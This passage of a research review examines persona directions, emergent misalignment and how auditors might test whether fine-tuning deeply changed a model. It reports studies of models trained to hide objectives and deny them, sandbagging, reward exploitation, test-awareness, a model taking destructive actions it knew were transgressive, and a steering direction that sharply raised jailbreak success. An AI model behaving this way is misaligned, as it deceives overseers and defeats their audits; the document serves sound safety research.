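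Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift with activation capping, which leaves activations alone until they fall below a chosen point on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the minimum reading. With $\tau = 2$, an activation with a reading of 0.5 is raised to 2, and one with a reading of 3 is unchanged. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama led to nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to prompts that assign a dangerous persona, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. This is good evidence that the position of activations along the axis affects behaviour as well as reflecting it.

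The finding that coding keeps a model in character may not hold for longer work. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions, some measured for up to 1,500 steps, and found substantial persona drift in some models. The drift it measured was behavioural, and mainly affected the models' style of speech and how they described themselves. A single reminder largely restored the intended style, which again suggests that the drift was shallow.

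### Persona features in misaligned models

Emergent misalignment (EM) is a harder case because the change is in the weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare the features in GPT-4o's activations before and after harmful fine-tuning.

The researchers began with 2.1 million features and kept the 1,000 whose activity rose most on a set of test questions. They then steered with each of these to find the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to text in which morally dubious characters speak and to jailbreak prompts that ask a model to adopt a persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned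 model they tested from every aligned one.

The feature also gave an early warning, as its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad and the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared once bad data made up 25% of a health dataset or 75% of a code dataset.

Several of the ten features don't look like values, because they respond to sarcasm or satire, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts without reducing its accuracy, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did reduce its accuracy. A model that has learned to give ironic bad advice would score as misaligned on many questions without having a goal of causing harm. The features show which kinds of text the model's activations now resemble, and the researchers acknowledge that they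 have a limited understanding of how the features produce behaviour.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the comparison on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Harmful training again strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those for safety and for being an assistant. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found stories about villains and domination.

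### Directions that misaligned models share

If unrelated harmful datasets change a model in the same way, the change probably isn't specific to any one dataset's topic. Soligo and colleagues found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models and used them to suppress misalignment across models, according to Haseeb and Tahir's *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026). Haseeb and Tahir asked whether such models also share components. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They then ranked 368 attention heads by how far each head moved the original model along the misalignment direction.

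Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each. The direction came from comparing misaligned with aligned answers, so Haseeb and Tahir warn that it may partly encode content or style.

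Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, controls for style better. Nadaf gave Qwen 2.5 14B the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations had to come from how the prompt described the speaker. Nadaf did this in four subject areas before any harmful training and found a subspace of four directions in each. The four subspaces overlapped by 0.51, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance. About 82% of what they shared lay outside a comparable subspace for writing style.

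Removing this subspace from the activations throughout harmful training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Adding the first subspace to the untouched model, which had given no misaligned answers, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

An important weakness of this result is that, with the subspace removed, the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was being trained on. The intervention may have prevented the model from representing a bad adviser at all, which would also prevent broad misalignment.

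### How little training reverses the change

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to one ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

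The recovery was less complete on a wider set of tests, where some harmful behaviours were still above their original level after 180 steps. Although its general conduct had recovered, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

Editing the weights directly was much less effective. Nadaf tried three ways of removing the persona subspace from misaligned models' weights, but none removed the disposition. After one edit, about 97% of the persona direction re-formed inside the space the edit had cleared. All three edits located the subspace in the weights the same way, so locating it differently might work.

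### A selected persona or a reshaped outlook

Researchers interpret these results in two ways. The first is that training selects a character the model could already play. Wang and colleagues suggest, in line with Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, that training on bad advice strengthens the personas that would give such advice, along with those personas' other habits.

In the second picture, training gives the model a different outlook. Sturgeon and colleagues lean toward this view. They conclude that EM changes underlying beliefs because claims denying or praising atrocities scored higher on their truth probe after training.

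Shared directions fit the first picture. Neither bad doctors nor bad financial advisers care about harm, so training on either dataset would make the same character more likely. Nadaf's subspace existed before the harmful training, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona directions form early in pre-training and still steer the finished model. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded versions of o3-mini for bad answers, the models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT".

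All this is consistent with the second picture. Training has to build a new outlook out of whatever the model already represents, including its idea of a villain. Models that start from the same weights and learn similar lessons would also probably change in similar ways. Shared directions therefore show that the change is general and uses existing material, but not that the old outlook is still there underneath.

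Easy reversal fits the selection account, but it doesn't rule out a change in the model's outlook. If the initial training only made the model less likely to perform the Assistant persona, a few good examples should bring the persona back, and their subject shouldn't matter much. The health advice result fits this well, as does the survival of some insecure coding after the model's general conduct had recovered. But a model could adopt a new outlook and then lose it, in which case quick reversal would show that the outlook was weakly established. The initial training was also short compared with the training that made GPT-4o an assistant, so we would expect the assistant behaviour to return easily under either account.

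Another argument for selection compares fine-tuning with steering. The two are the same operation if fine-tuning adds a constant vector $b$ to a model's activations and $b = \alpha v$ for an existing persona direction $v$. Beckmann and Butlin argue in *Where is the Mind?* that fine-tuning can work this way. Real fine-tuning seems to do more, since misaligned answers fell by only 36% when Nadaf removed the persona subspace from an already misaligned model. The remaining misaligned answers may come from other mechanisms, or removing the subspace at that stage may be a weaker intervention.

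The best behavioural evidence for selection is a control from the original work on EM by Betley and colleagues. Training on insecure code made models broadly misaligned, but the effect largely disappeared when the user asked for nearly identical code as examples for a security course. The difference must therefore lie in what the code implied about the person writing it. Nadaf could only partly reproduce this result. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the first step on the educational version. But after training, the educational models gave misaligned answers at least as often (4.5% to 8.0%, against 1.8% to 5.2% for the insecure-code models).

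The training method also matters. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, updating all the weights of the instruction-tuned Qwen model moved it away from the misalignment persona, whether it was trained on secure or insecure code, and produced almost no misaligned behaviour. Yet these models had moved as far from the original alignment direction as any others. Losing some of the Assistant's character was therefore not enough to cause EM; the model also had to move towards a harmful persona. This suggests that, at least in that model, EM comes from selecting a harmful persona rather than from a general loss of good behaviour.

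*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) found that one axis accounted for about 80% of the variation in how traits shifted across seven harmful datasets and four models. Movement along this axis combined less helpfulness and harmlessness with more power-seeking. But when training updated all the weights, the shift reached its full size within ten steps, and after that its size no longer indicated how misaligned a model was becoming.

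A third possibility is that harmful training damages the model's ability to play distinct characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by training a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires in each persona as it did before. If the Assistant still turned harmful while the other personas stayed distinct, this damage would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

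The first two pictures both predict the rise in Sturgeon and colleagues' probe scores. A selected villain would presumably have a villain's beliefs, and Lampinen and colleagues found that truth readings can follow the role a model is playing. The two pictures differ on whether the old character, with its old readings, remains intact and available.

### Does Qwen3 predict its own persona's mistakes?

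The selection account would gain support if a model that has learned a fact could still get it wrong because the character it plays would. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tested this by training Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 documents describing Qwen3 as holding a false belief. One such belief was that the enzyme complex pyruvate dehydrogenase doesn't need lipoic acid.

If the model predicts what its persona would say, it should make the mistake when its system prompt names it Qwen3 and answer correctly when the prompt names it Claude. If the model is the persona, it should use everything it has learned and answer correctly under both names. The researchers asked eight questions about the fact itself and eight about what Qwen3 believes.

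Under every prompt, the trained model said that Qwen3 held the false belief. It made the mistake itself more often when called Qwen3, and most often when told to role-play as Qwen3. The effect was much weaker for beliefs that could hurt someone, such as the claim that a toxic nickel compound forms only in industrial conditions. One exception was a model trained to think that Qwen3 believes the Great Wall of China is visible from space, which repeated the error just as often when called Claude. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model described Qwen3's error but didn't make it.

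In a related test, they taught the model facts from 2025, along with the fact that Qwen3's knowledge ends in 2024. The model seldom acted as if it lacked this newer knowledge, declining to answer questions about the 2025 facts 5% of the time when called Qwen3, 2% when called Claude and 17% when asked to role-play as Qwen3.

The researchers had expected a larger effect and regard this as a negative result. They conclude that Qwen3 behaves to some extent like a predictor but is mostly well described as just being its persona. Even the modest effect may come from obedience, since a model might treat "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to act like the Qwen3 it has read about. The effect for dangerous beliefs may be weak because the system choosing the words has values of its own, or because safety training suppressed dangerous answers whatever the character believes.

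All of this evidence is behavioural. Applying a truth probe to the lipoic acid claim under both names could add to it. If the probe classified the claim as false under both names while the model's answers differed, the model would be producing a claim it represents as false because its character would make that claim.

### Directions for values

Most of the directions so far come from asking a model to play a part, so they may represent instruction-following as well as character. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, measured how much. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, which include power, tradition and benevolence. For each value, they used the usual subtraction to make one direction from answers in which the model expressed the value unprompted, and another from answers given under a system prompt that told the model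 to hold it.

The two directions partly overlapped. The part they shared arranged values much as Schwartz's theory arranges human values, with similar values close together. This suggests that the directions capture what the values mean, not just a few words associated with each.

The prompted directions also contained a tendency to comply with the prompt, which has nothing to do with any particular value. Han and colleagues subtracted each unprompted direction from its prompted counterpart, and the ten differences pointed in similar directions. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along the average difference raised the success rate of jailbreak prompts on one test from 13.3% to 97.2%. Steering along it also made models follow some instructions about translation more closely.

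This result is a reason for caution about persona vectors and the assistant axis, since both rely on prompted characters. Even the unprompted directions were built from what the model wrote, and a model can write warmly about tradition without giving up anything for it. *BACH-V* (2026) goes a little further by showing that steering Qwen 3 8B along directions for particular values changed its decisions as well as its interpretation of events. Those decisions were described in text, so the result doesn't show that the model would pursue the value in a long task.

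### Preferences that change with the character

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly offered Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs of tasks and let each model choose which to do. They used these choices to score how much the model favoured each task, then trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

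The probe's direction, called a preference vector, also controlled what Gemma chose. Adding it to the text of one task and subtracting it from the other moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction had no effect.

They next prompted Gemma to adopt an evil persona and scored answers that carried out harmful or harmless requests. With Gemma as the ordinary Assistant, its readings were 4.52 points lower for harmful answers than for harmless ones. Under the evil persona, they were 1.15 points higher. A separate probe, trained on a text encoder that represents only a conversation's content, still scored the harmless answers higher, so the content alone doesn't easily explain the reversal.

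A probe trained on the Assistant's choices also weakly predicted the evil persona's choices, with a correlation of 0.24. The two personas' preferences were slightly opposed (−0.15), so a probe that had learned only what the Assistant likes should have scored below zero. Across seven personas, each probe predicted the other personas' choices better than the similarity of their preferences would suggest. The personas seem to share some internal mechanism for representing a task as attractive, though they differ in which tasks they find attractive.

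The preference vector is the closest to a direction for values in this section, because it is derived from choices and steering along it changes them. But it tracks what the current character favours. When Gilg and colleagues steered along it in open conversation, the evil persona became more evil, while the Assistant did not. They also looked for preferences that stayed the same under every persona and found no clear sign of any. Lampinen and colleagues' probe for ethics questions similarly reversed on opposite day.

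Obedience remains a partial explanation, since a model that chooses a cruel task is following its evil persona prompt. However, steering could make the model choose tasks that conflicted with its persona prompt. The vector also isn't specific to preferences. It separated true from false statements by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen, so it may partly represent whether a statement is acceptable in general.

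Evidence on trained characters is thinner and conflicting. In Llama 3.1 8B, preference probes carried over to characters created by fine-tuning. In Qwen 3.5 122B, they barely carried over between the Assistant and a model fine-tuned to be a sadist, in either direction. Training may have given the sadist its own representation of preferences, which would be a deeper change than any prompt produced. But the result may instead reflect the choice of model, since steering with the preference vector didn't work on that Qwen model even before the training, and larger models may represent characters more separately. Tracking one preference probe through harmful training and the short retraining that restores good behaviour would show whether the Assistant's original preferences return or the model learns new ones that resemble them.

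## Using representation stability in an audit

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model, its manner changes, and an auditor has to determine how deep the change goes. The auditor can check whether the model's internal readings have stayed the same, but readings can be stable in several ways, some of which have little to do with the model's character. For example, if a truth probe still classifies "the aether exists" as false, that suggests, but doesn't establish, that the model has learned little more than a new way of talking.

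### Kinds of stability

| Kind of stability | What stays fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Across contexts | The weights and the claim | The surrounding text, such as a persona prompt |
| Across checkpoints | The claim and the surrounding text | The weights, before and after training |
| Under relabelling | The weights, the text and the activations | The labels that train the probe |

Gemma's readings on chakras reversed during a conversation while its weights stayed the same, so they were unstable across contexts. Comparing checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved at different points in training) on the same prompt shows what training changed. When comparing either contexts or checkpoints, the auditor should look at a claim's position relative to control statements.

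Stability under relabelling is less intuitive. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure it with a method called P-StaT, short for Perturbation Stability of Truth. They start with a probe that separates true statements from everything else, including statements about fiction (the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean) and about invented things (the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates). They then relabel one of these groups as true, retrain the probe and count how many real truths it no longer accepts:

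$$\rho = \frac{|B_0 \setminus B_1|}{|B_0|}$$

Here $B_0$ is the set of true test statements that the original probe classifies as true, and $B_1$ is the corresponding set for the retrained probe. For example, if the original probe classifies 300 true statements as true and the retrained one classifies 12 of those as false, $\rho$ is 0.04.

Across 21 open models, this rate stayed below 0.02 for statements about cities, 0.04 for medicines and 0.08 for word meanings. Dies and colleagues found far higher rates when the model read 100 of the fictional or invented statements in a prompt before judging a true one. After reading about invented cities, the median model rejected just over half of the city facts it had accepted before, compared with about a quarter after reading about fictional places.

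Comparing the probe and prompt versions doesn't show that a model's representations are much sturdier than its answers. The probe version leaves the model and its activations unchanged, so a low rate shows only that a batch of wrong labels barely moves the boundary. In the prompt version, the model has to deal with a hundred odd statements, but the probe readings weren't taken in that situation. Dies and colleagues also note that they studied fixed weights, so their results don't show how stable the boundary would be during training.

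P-StaT could still help an auditor choose test statements. The truths that dropped out tended to be ambiguous, obscure or borderline, such as the claim that Lima is in the United States (there is a Lima in Ohio) or that a violin is a string. If the reading for such a claim changes after training, it may be because the claim is fragile.

### A proposed test sequence

The following sequence is a proposal. Most of its parts come from published experiments, but nobody has validated the combination. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model to speak as Darwin and uses it with a system prompt that names him.

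1. Assemble a panel of factual statements and choices. The statements should include false beliefs of Darwin's era, matched falsehoods he would have rejected, truths he would have accepted, truths he would have rejected, and unrelated facts. The choices should be between tasks that take similar effort but serve different ends, such as drafting a fair contract and drafting one that hides a fee. Pairs that differ only in topic can serve as controls.
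2. Take baseline readings from the original model, using the same chat format and token position as in the later steps. Ask the model each question many times and set aside the claims on which its answers vary. Also train a second copy on harmless text of similar length and style, for comparison.
3. Read the altered model with the persona prompt in place, using both the frozen probe and a retrained one.
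4. Remove the persona prompt, start a new conversation and take the readings again. Repeat this with other cues that might bring the character back, such as the date 1882.
5. Present each claim as the model's own earlier answer and challenge it. Then ask questions whose answers depend on the claim. Do the same with true claims and with the matched falsehoods.
6. Have the model choose between the tasks, with and without the persona prompt.

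The two probes in step 3 can disagree. When Sturgeon and colleagues used OCT on Llama, modern truths that the era rejected scored as less true on the retrained probes, but the frozen probe did not confirm this. In a behavioural test, the OCT models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did, which supports the retrained probes' result. The trained characters were normally tested with the persona prompt still in place, so some of the denials may have been performance, and step 4 would help to show how many.

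An auditor could also ask the model to leave its role without starting a new conversation. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda at Google DeepMind tried this on scenarios from MASK, a set of prompts that cast a model as someone with a reason to lie. They followed up with "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" This almost always made Gemini drop the character and say that it was Gemini. But when a plausible system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They think the prompt without "pretend" changed what Gemini believed about its own identity. If they are right, a model can sincerely adopt some prompted identities, and an auditor shouldn't assume that every prompted identity is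 a performance.

### What the result patterns support

| Factual readings under the persona | Challenge and reasoning | Choices between tasks | Without the persona prompt | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near baseline | Gives up the character's claims | Near baseline | Nothing remains | A performance |
| Character's beliefs rise, matched falsehoods don't | Defends and uses the beliefs | May change | Nothing remains | A temporary change, or obedience to the prompt |
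| Character's beliefs rise, matched falsehoods don't | Defends and uses the beliefs | May change | Change remains | A changed factual outlook, or a new default character |
| Near baseline | Reasons from modern facts | Change | Change remains | Changed values with beliefs intact |
| Near baseline | Defends falsehoods of every kind | May change | Change remains | A stubborn manner, or beliefs that the probe misses |
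| All claims move together, including controls | Hard to interpret | Hard to interpret | Change may remain | A measurement fault, or general damage to the model |

Published results resemble several of these patterns. The historical characters created by prompts or supervised fine-tuning mostly look like performances. The emergently misaligned models that defended false claims about AI domination and even about Paris look more like the stubborn case.

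No pattern separates a changed factual outlook from a new default character who holds the same views. This may not matter much for a release decision, because either would carry over into ordinary use. It matters more for a repair, because a short round of good examples may be enough to bring back the old character if it is intact, whereas the developer might need to retrain the model on the facts themselves to correct a changed outlook.

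The auditor should also set the thresholds in advance. "Near baseline" could mean within the spread of the matched falsehoods, or within the shift that harmless training produced in the second copy. Otherwise, the auditor's opinion of a model could easily influence whether they call a lift of 0.1 large or small.

### Stable beliefs and changed values

A model can keep every factual representation and still act on different values, which is the most serious gap in a stability test. An embezzler and an honest accountant may agree on every figure in the accounts. If training changed a model's values in this way, a truth probe would give the same readings before and after, so stable readings don't show that the values stayed the same.

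Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which anyone who knows two can make a reasonable guess about the third. An animal's desires are fairly easy to guess, so its actions reveal something about its beliefs. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. A good truth probe would identify some of the beliefs, but the auditor would also have to observe the model's actions. If the actions had changed and the beliefs had not, that would point to changed desires or changed instructions.

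Many harmful dispositions don't depend on any false belief. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of models with hidden behaviours for auditors to find. Some subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests when they discuss policy, and others steer conversations towards an emotional bond with the user. A model could do either while representing every fact about Russia or the user correctly.

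Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, which reports the model's tests at release, describes a similar gap in a commercial model. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. A probe for whether an action breaks the rules would therefore have given the correct reading even though the model still took the action.

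This case also shows why replacing the factual statements with moral ones isn't enough. A model can represent "Deleting this file without permission is wrong" as true without that having much influence on what it does. A measure of values has to be tied to choices, so the preference vectors of Gilg and colleagues are a better starting point than a truth probe applied to moral statements.

Even a preference probe would have to do more before an auditor could rely on it:

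- It would have to separate what the model favours from what the prompt asks for. One way is to use choices in which the persona's instructions and its supposed values point in different directions.
- It would have to predict costly choices, such as whether a model gives up a high score on a coding task in order to report a flaw in its own work.
- It would have to work across characters, since a good reading for the Assistant shows little about the evil persona that another prompt might bring out.
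- It would have to predict what models do in long tasks with tools. In pure conversation, as Smith and colleagues point out, a model's statements are its only actions, so it never has the chance to say one thing and do another.

Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that their tests of belief depth cover only isolated facts, while many safety applications may involve whole systems of belief or views about what is right. Parts of their design could still be used to test how deeply a model holds a value. An auditor could check whether the model acts on the value in tasks that never mention it, and whether it still does so after someone argues against it.

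### How many alarms would be right

Suppose researchers solved these problems and had a fairly good test for deep change. To use made-up numbers, say 10 of 100 fine-tuned models are deeply changed, and the test catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

The test then flags 8 of the changed models and 9 of the 90 others, which makes 17 alarms, of which 8 are right. An auditor who treated every alarm as proof would be wrong slightly more often than right. The general formula is

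$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

where $p$ is the share of models that are deeply changed, $s$ is the share of those that the test catches, and $f$ is the share of the others that it wrongly flags. If only 1 model in 100 were deeply changed, about 7% of alarms would be right.

A clean result would be more informative. The test clears 83 models, and 2 of them are deeply changed, so the risk for a cleared model falls from 10% to about 2.4%. Whether 2.4% is low enough depends on what the model will be allowed to do.

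A second test would help reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, and the auditor ran it only on the 17 flagged models, about 88% of the models it flagged again would be deeply changed. However, the two tests together would miss between 3 and 4 of the 10 changed models, up from 2. Independence is also a strong assumption. A model's obedience to its persona prompt can both distort a truth probe and make the model stick to its answers when challenged, so the two tests may be wrong about the same models.

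### Audits with known answers

To estimate real error rates, researchers need models whose condition they already know. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and others gave a model a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward and trained it to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found it. Such an audit can therefore succeed, but four teams and one model are weak evidence about which tools work.

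*AuditBench* is larger, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to act as PRISM-4, a fictional model from a fictional company, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or synthetic documents, then trained the model not to confess using either SFT or KTO, a stronger method that penalises confessions directly. There is one model for each combination.

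The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text.

Five of the tools read or changed the target's activations. On average, they made this much difference compared with ordinary chat:

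| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | SFT | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | SFT | About the same |
| Synthetic documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Example conversations | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

Internal tools therefore helped mainly with the easiest targets. This is discouraging, because a developer's ordinary training data probably looks more like example conversations than like documents describing a flaw.

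Some failures came from the investigator agent rather than its tools. In models that cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent had this clue but kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. One tool, steering towards honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted to misalignment they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

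Tools that read the model's internals also clearly helped the agent find a hidden scepticism about AI regulation. With ordinary chat it succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 using the sparse autoencoder and 14 using a tool that describes activations in words. Two of the tools that used only prompts did slightly better, with 15 each.

These results bear only indirectly on a stability test, because none of the tools compared a truth probe's readings before and after training. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark measures how often an investigator finds one (the counterpart to the invented 80%), but not how often it would raise an alarm about a normal model (the counterpart to the invented 10%). The system prompt always identified the model as PRISM-4, so the success rates don't show how much of the behaviours would remain without that prompt.

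A 2025 study by Julian Minder and others, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, gives another reason to compare checkpoints. An AI agent that compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. However, narrow fine-tuning seems to leave unusually clear traces, so a change that built up over a long and varied training run might be harder to spot.

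Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, also report a better result for internal tools. They train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone, rewarding the pair when the reconstruction is close. Agents with this tool did better than the baselines at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, even without access to its training data. The reward only requires the descriptions to be useful for reconstruction, not true, so an auditor would want to confirm anything important by another method.

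### Missing ground truth

In *AuditBench*, the researchers know what each model does because they trained it to do it. They don't know how deeply the behaviour goes, which is what the stability test is supposed to measure. Smith and colleagues raise the same difficulty for deception detectors, arguing that the field doesn't yet have the clear examples of deceptive and honest behaviour by models that are needed to evaluate a detector.

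A deceptive act may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. An experimenter could find out more by watching how the dog responds to a sceptical owner. Similarly, a model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be trying to mislead her or may be acting on reflex, and we can't tell which from its output alone.

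Role-play makes the labels even less certain. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance and surrounded the dialogue with descriptions of the agent's rigid posture and unwavering gaze. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but it reads more like a scene from a thriller, and the model may have taken the prompt as a request for one.

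Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of model lies by Kretschmar and others, tries to avoid the question of intent by counting a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. Smith and colleagues think this is a promising target, but it still requires knowing what the model believes in that context. In an early version of one of its datasets, the user asks a biology question, says that the right answer will help to build a bioweapon, and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose to disrupt the plan, so it hid little from the user. The Liars' Bench team has since made the dataset less heavy-handed.

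Slocum and colleagues gave models false facts either through a system prompt or through synthetic documents, and these may be the nearest thing to known answers for tests of depth. The prompted facts held up much less well under scrutiny. An auditor could at least require the test sequence to distinguish the two kinds of model while the prompt is still in place, which a standard truth probe mostly failed to do. Success would be encouraging, though it would cover only the extremes of depth, and only for facts.

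### Internal readings in release decisions

Developers already use internal readings before release, mainly to find out what a model was aware of when it acted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes such analyses, including large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning and a study of overly aggressive actions. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their activation descriptions to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. These analyses don't test whether a model's beliefs or values survived training.

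The weight these readings carry in a decision is harder to determine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely in its models. Its alignment assessment supports one of the four claims behind that conclusion, and the other three concern earlier models and how training works. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low". It refers to the August report for the reason, which is that models' actions in incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had increased uncertainty.

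Internal readings may become more important as written reasoning becomes less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes monitoring activations, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team also investigates incidents, including one during cyber testing by the UK AI Security Institute, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

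An outside auditor usually can't do any of this without the developer's help. Probing requires activations, and comparing a frozen probe with a retrained one requires both the original and the altered weights. The developer could run the probes, but the auditor would have to trust that it used the right checkpoints. *AuditBench* suggests that an auditor with only prompts might not lose much. But in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor and others, auditors could not identify deliberately underperforming models from inputs and outputs alone.

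### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic also uses internal readings to estimate how often a model's behaviour in a test depends on knowing that it is being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of the test to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

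cheema objects that the system card barely estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. The direction matters to an auditor. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will make an audit look too reassuring, while a model that plays along with an obviously staged scenario may look worse than it is.

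A stability test can mislead if both readings come from the same artificial situation. A panel of short statements about the aether and the planets looks like a test whether or not there is a persona prompt, so the readings could agree with each other and still differ from those in real use. An auditor could reduce this problem by placing the statements in ordinary user conversations and checking whether the readings match those from the bare panel.

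The auditor could also check which prompts seem staged. Smith and colleagues showed several Google models a set of system prompts and asked whether the models were likely to encounter them in real use. The larger and newer models found most of the MASK scenarios unconvincing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. The auditor could put the same questions to the model under audit and rewrite any prompts it finds unconvincing. These questions belong in separate conversations, because asking them may make the model notice signs of staging it would otherwise have missed.
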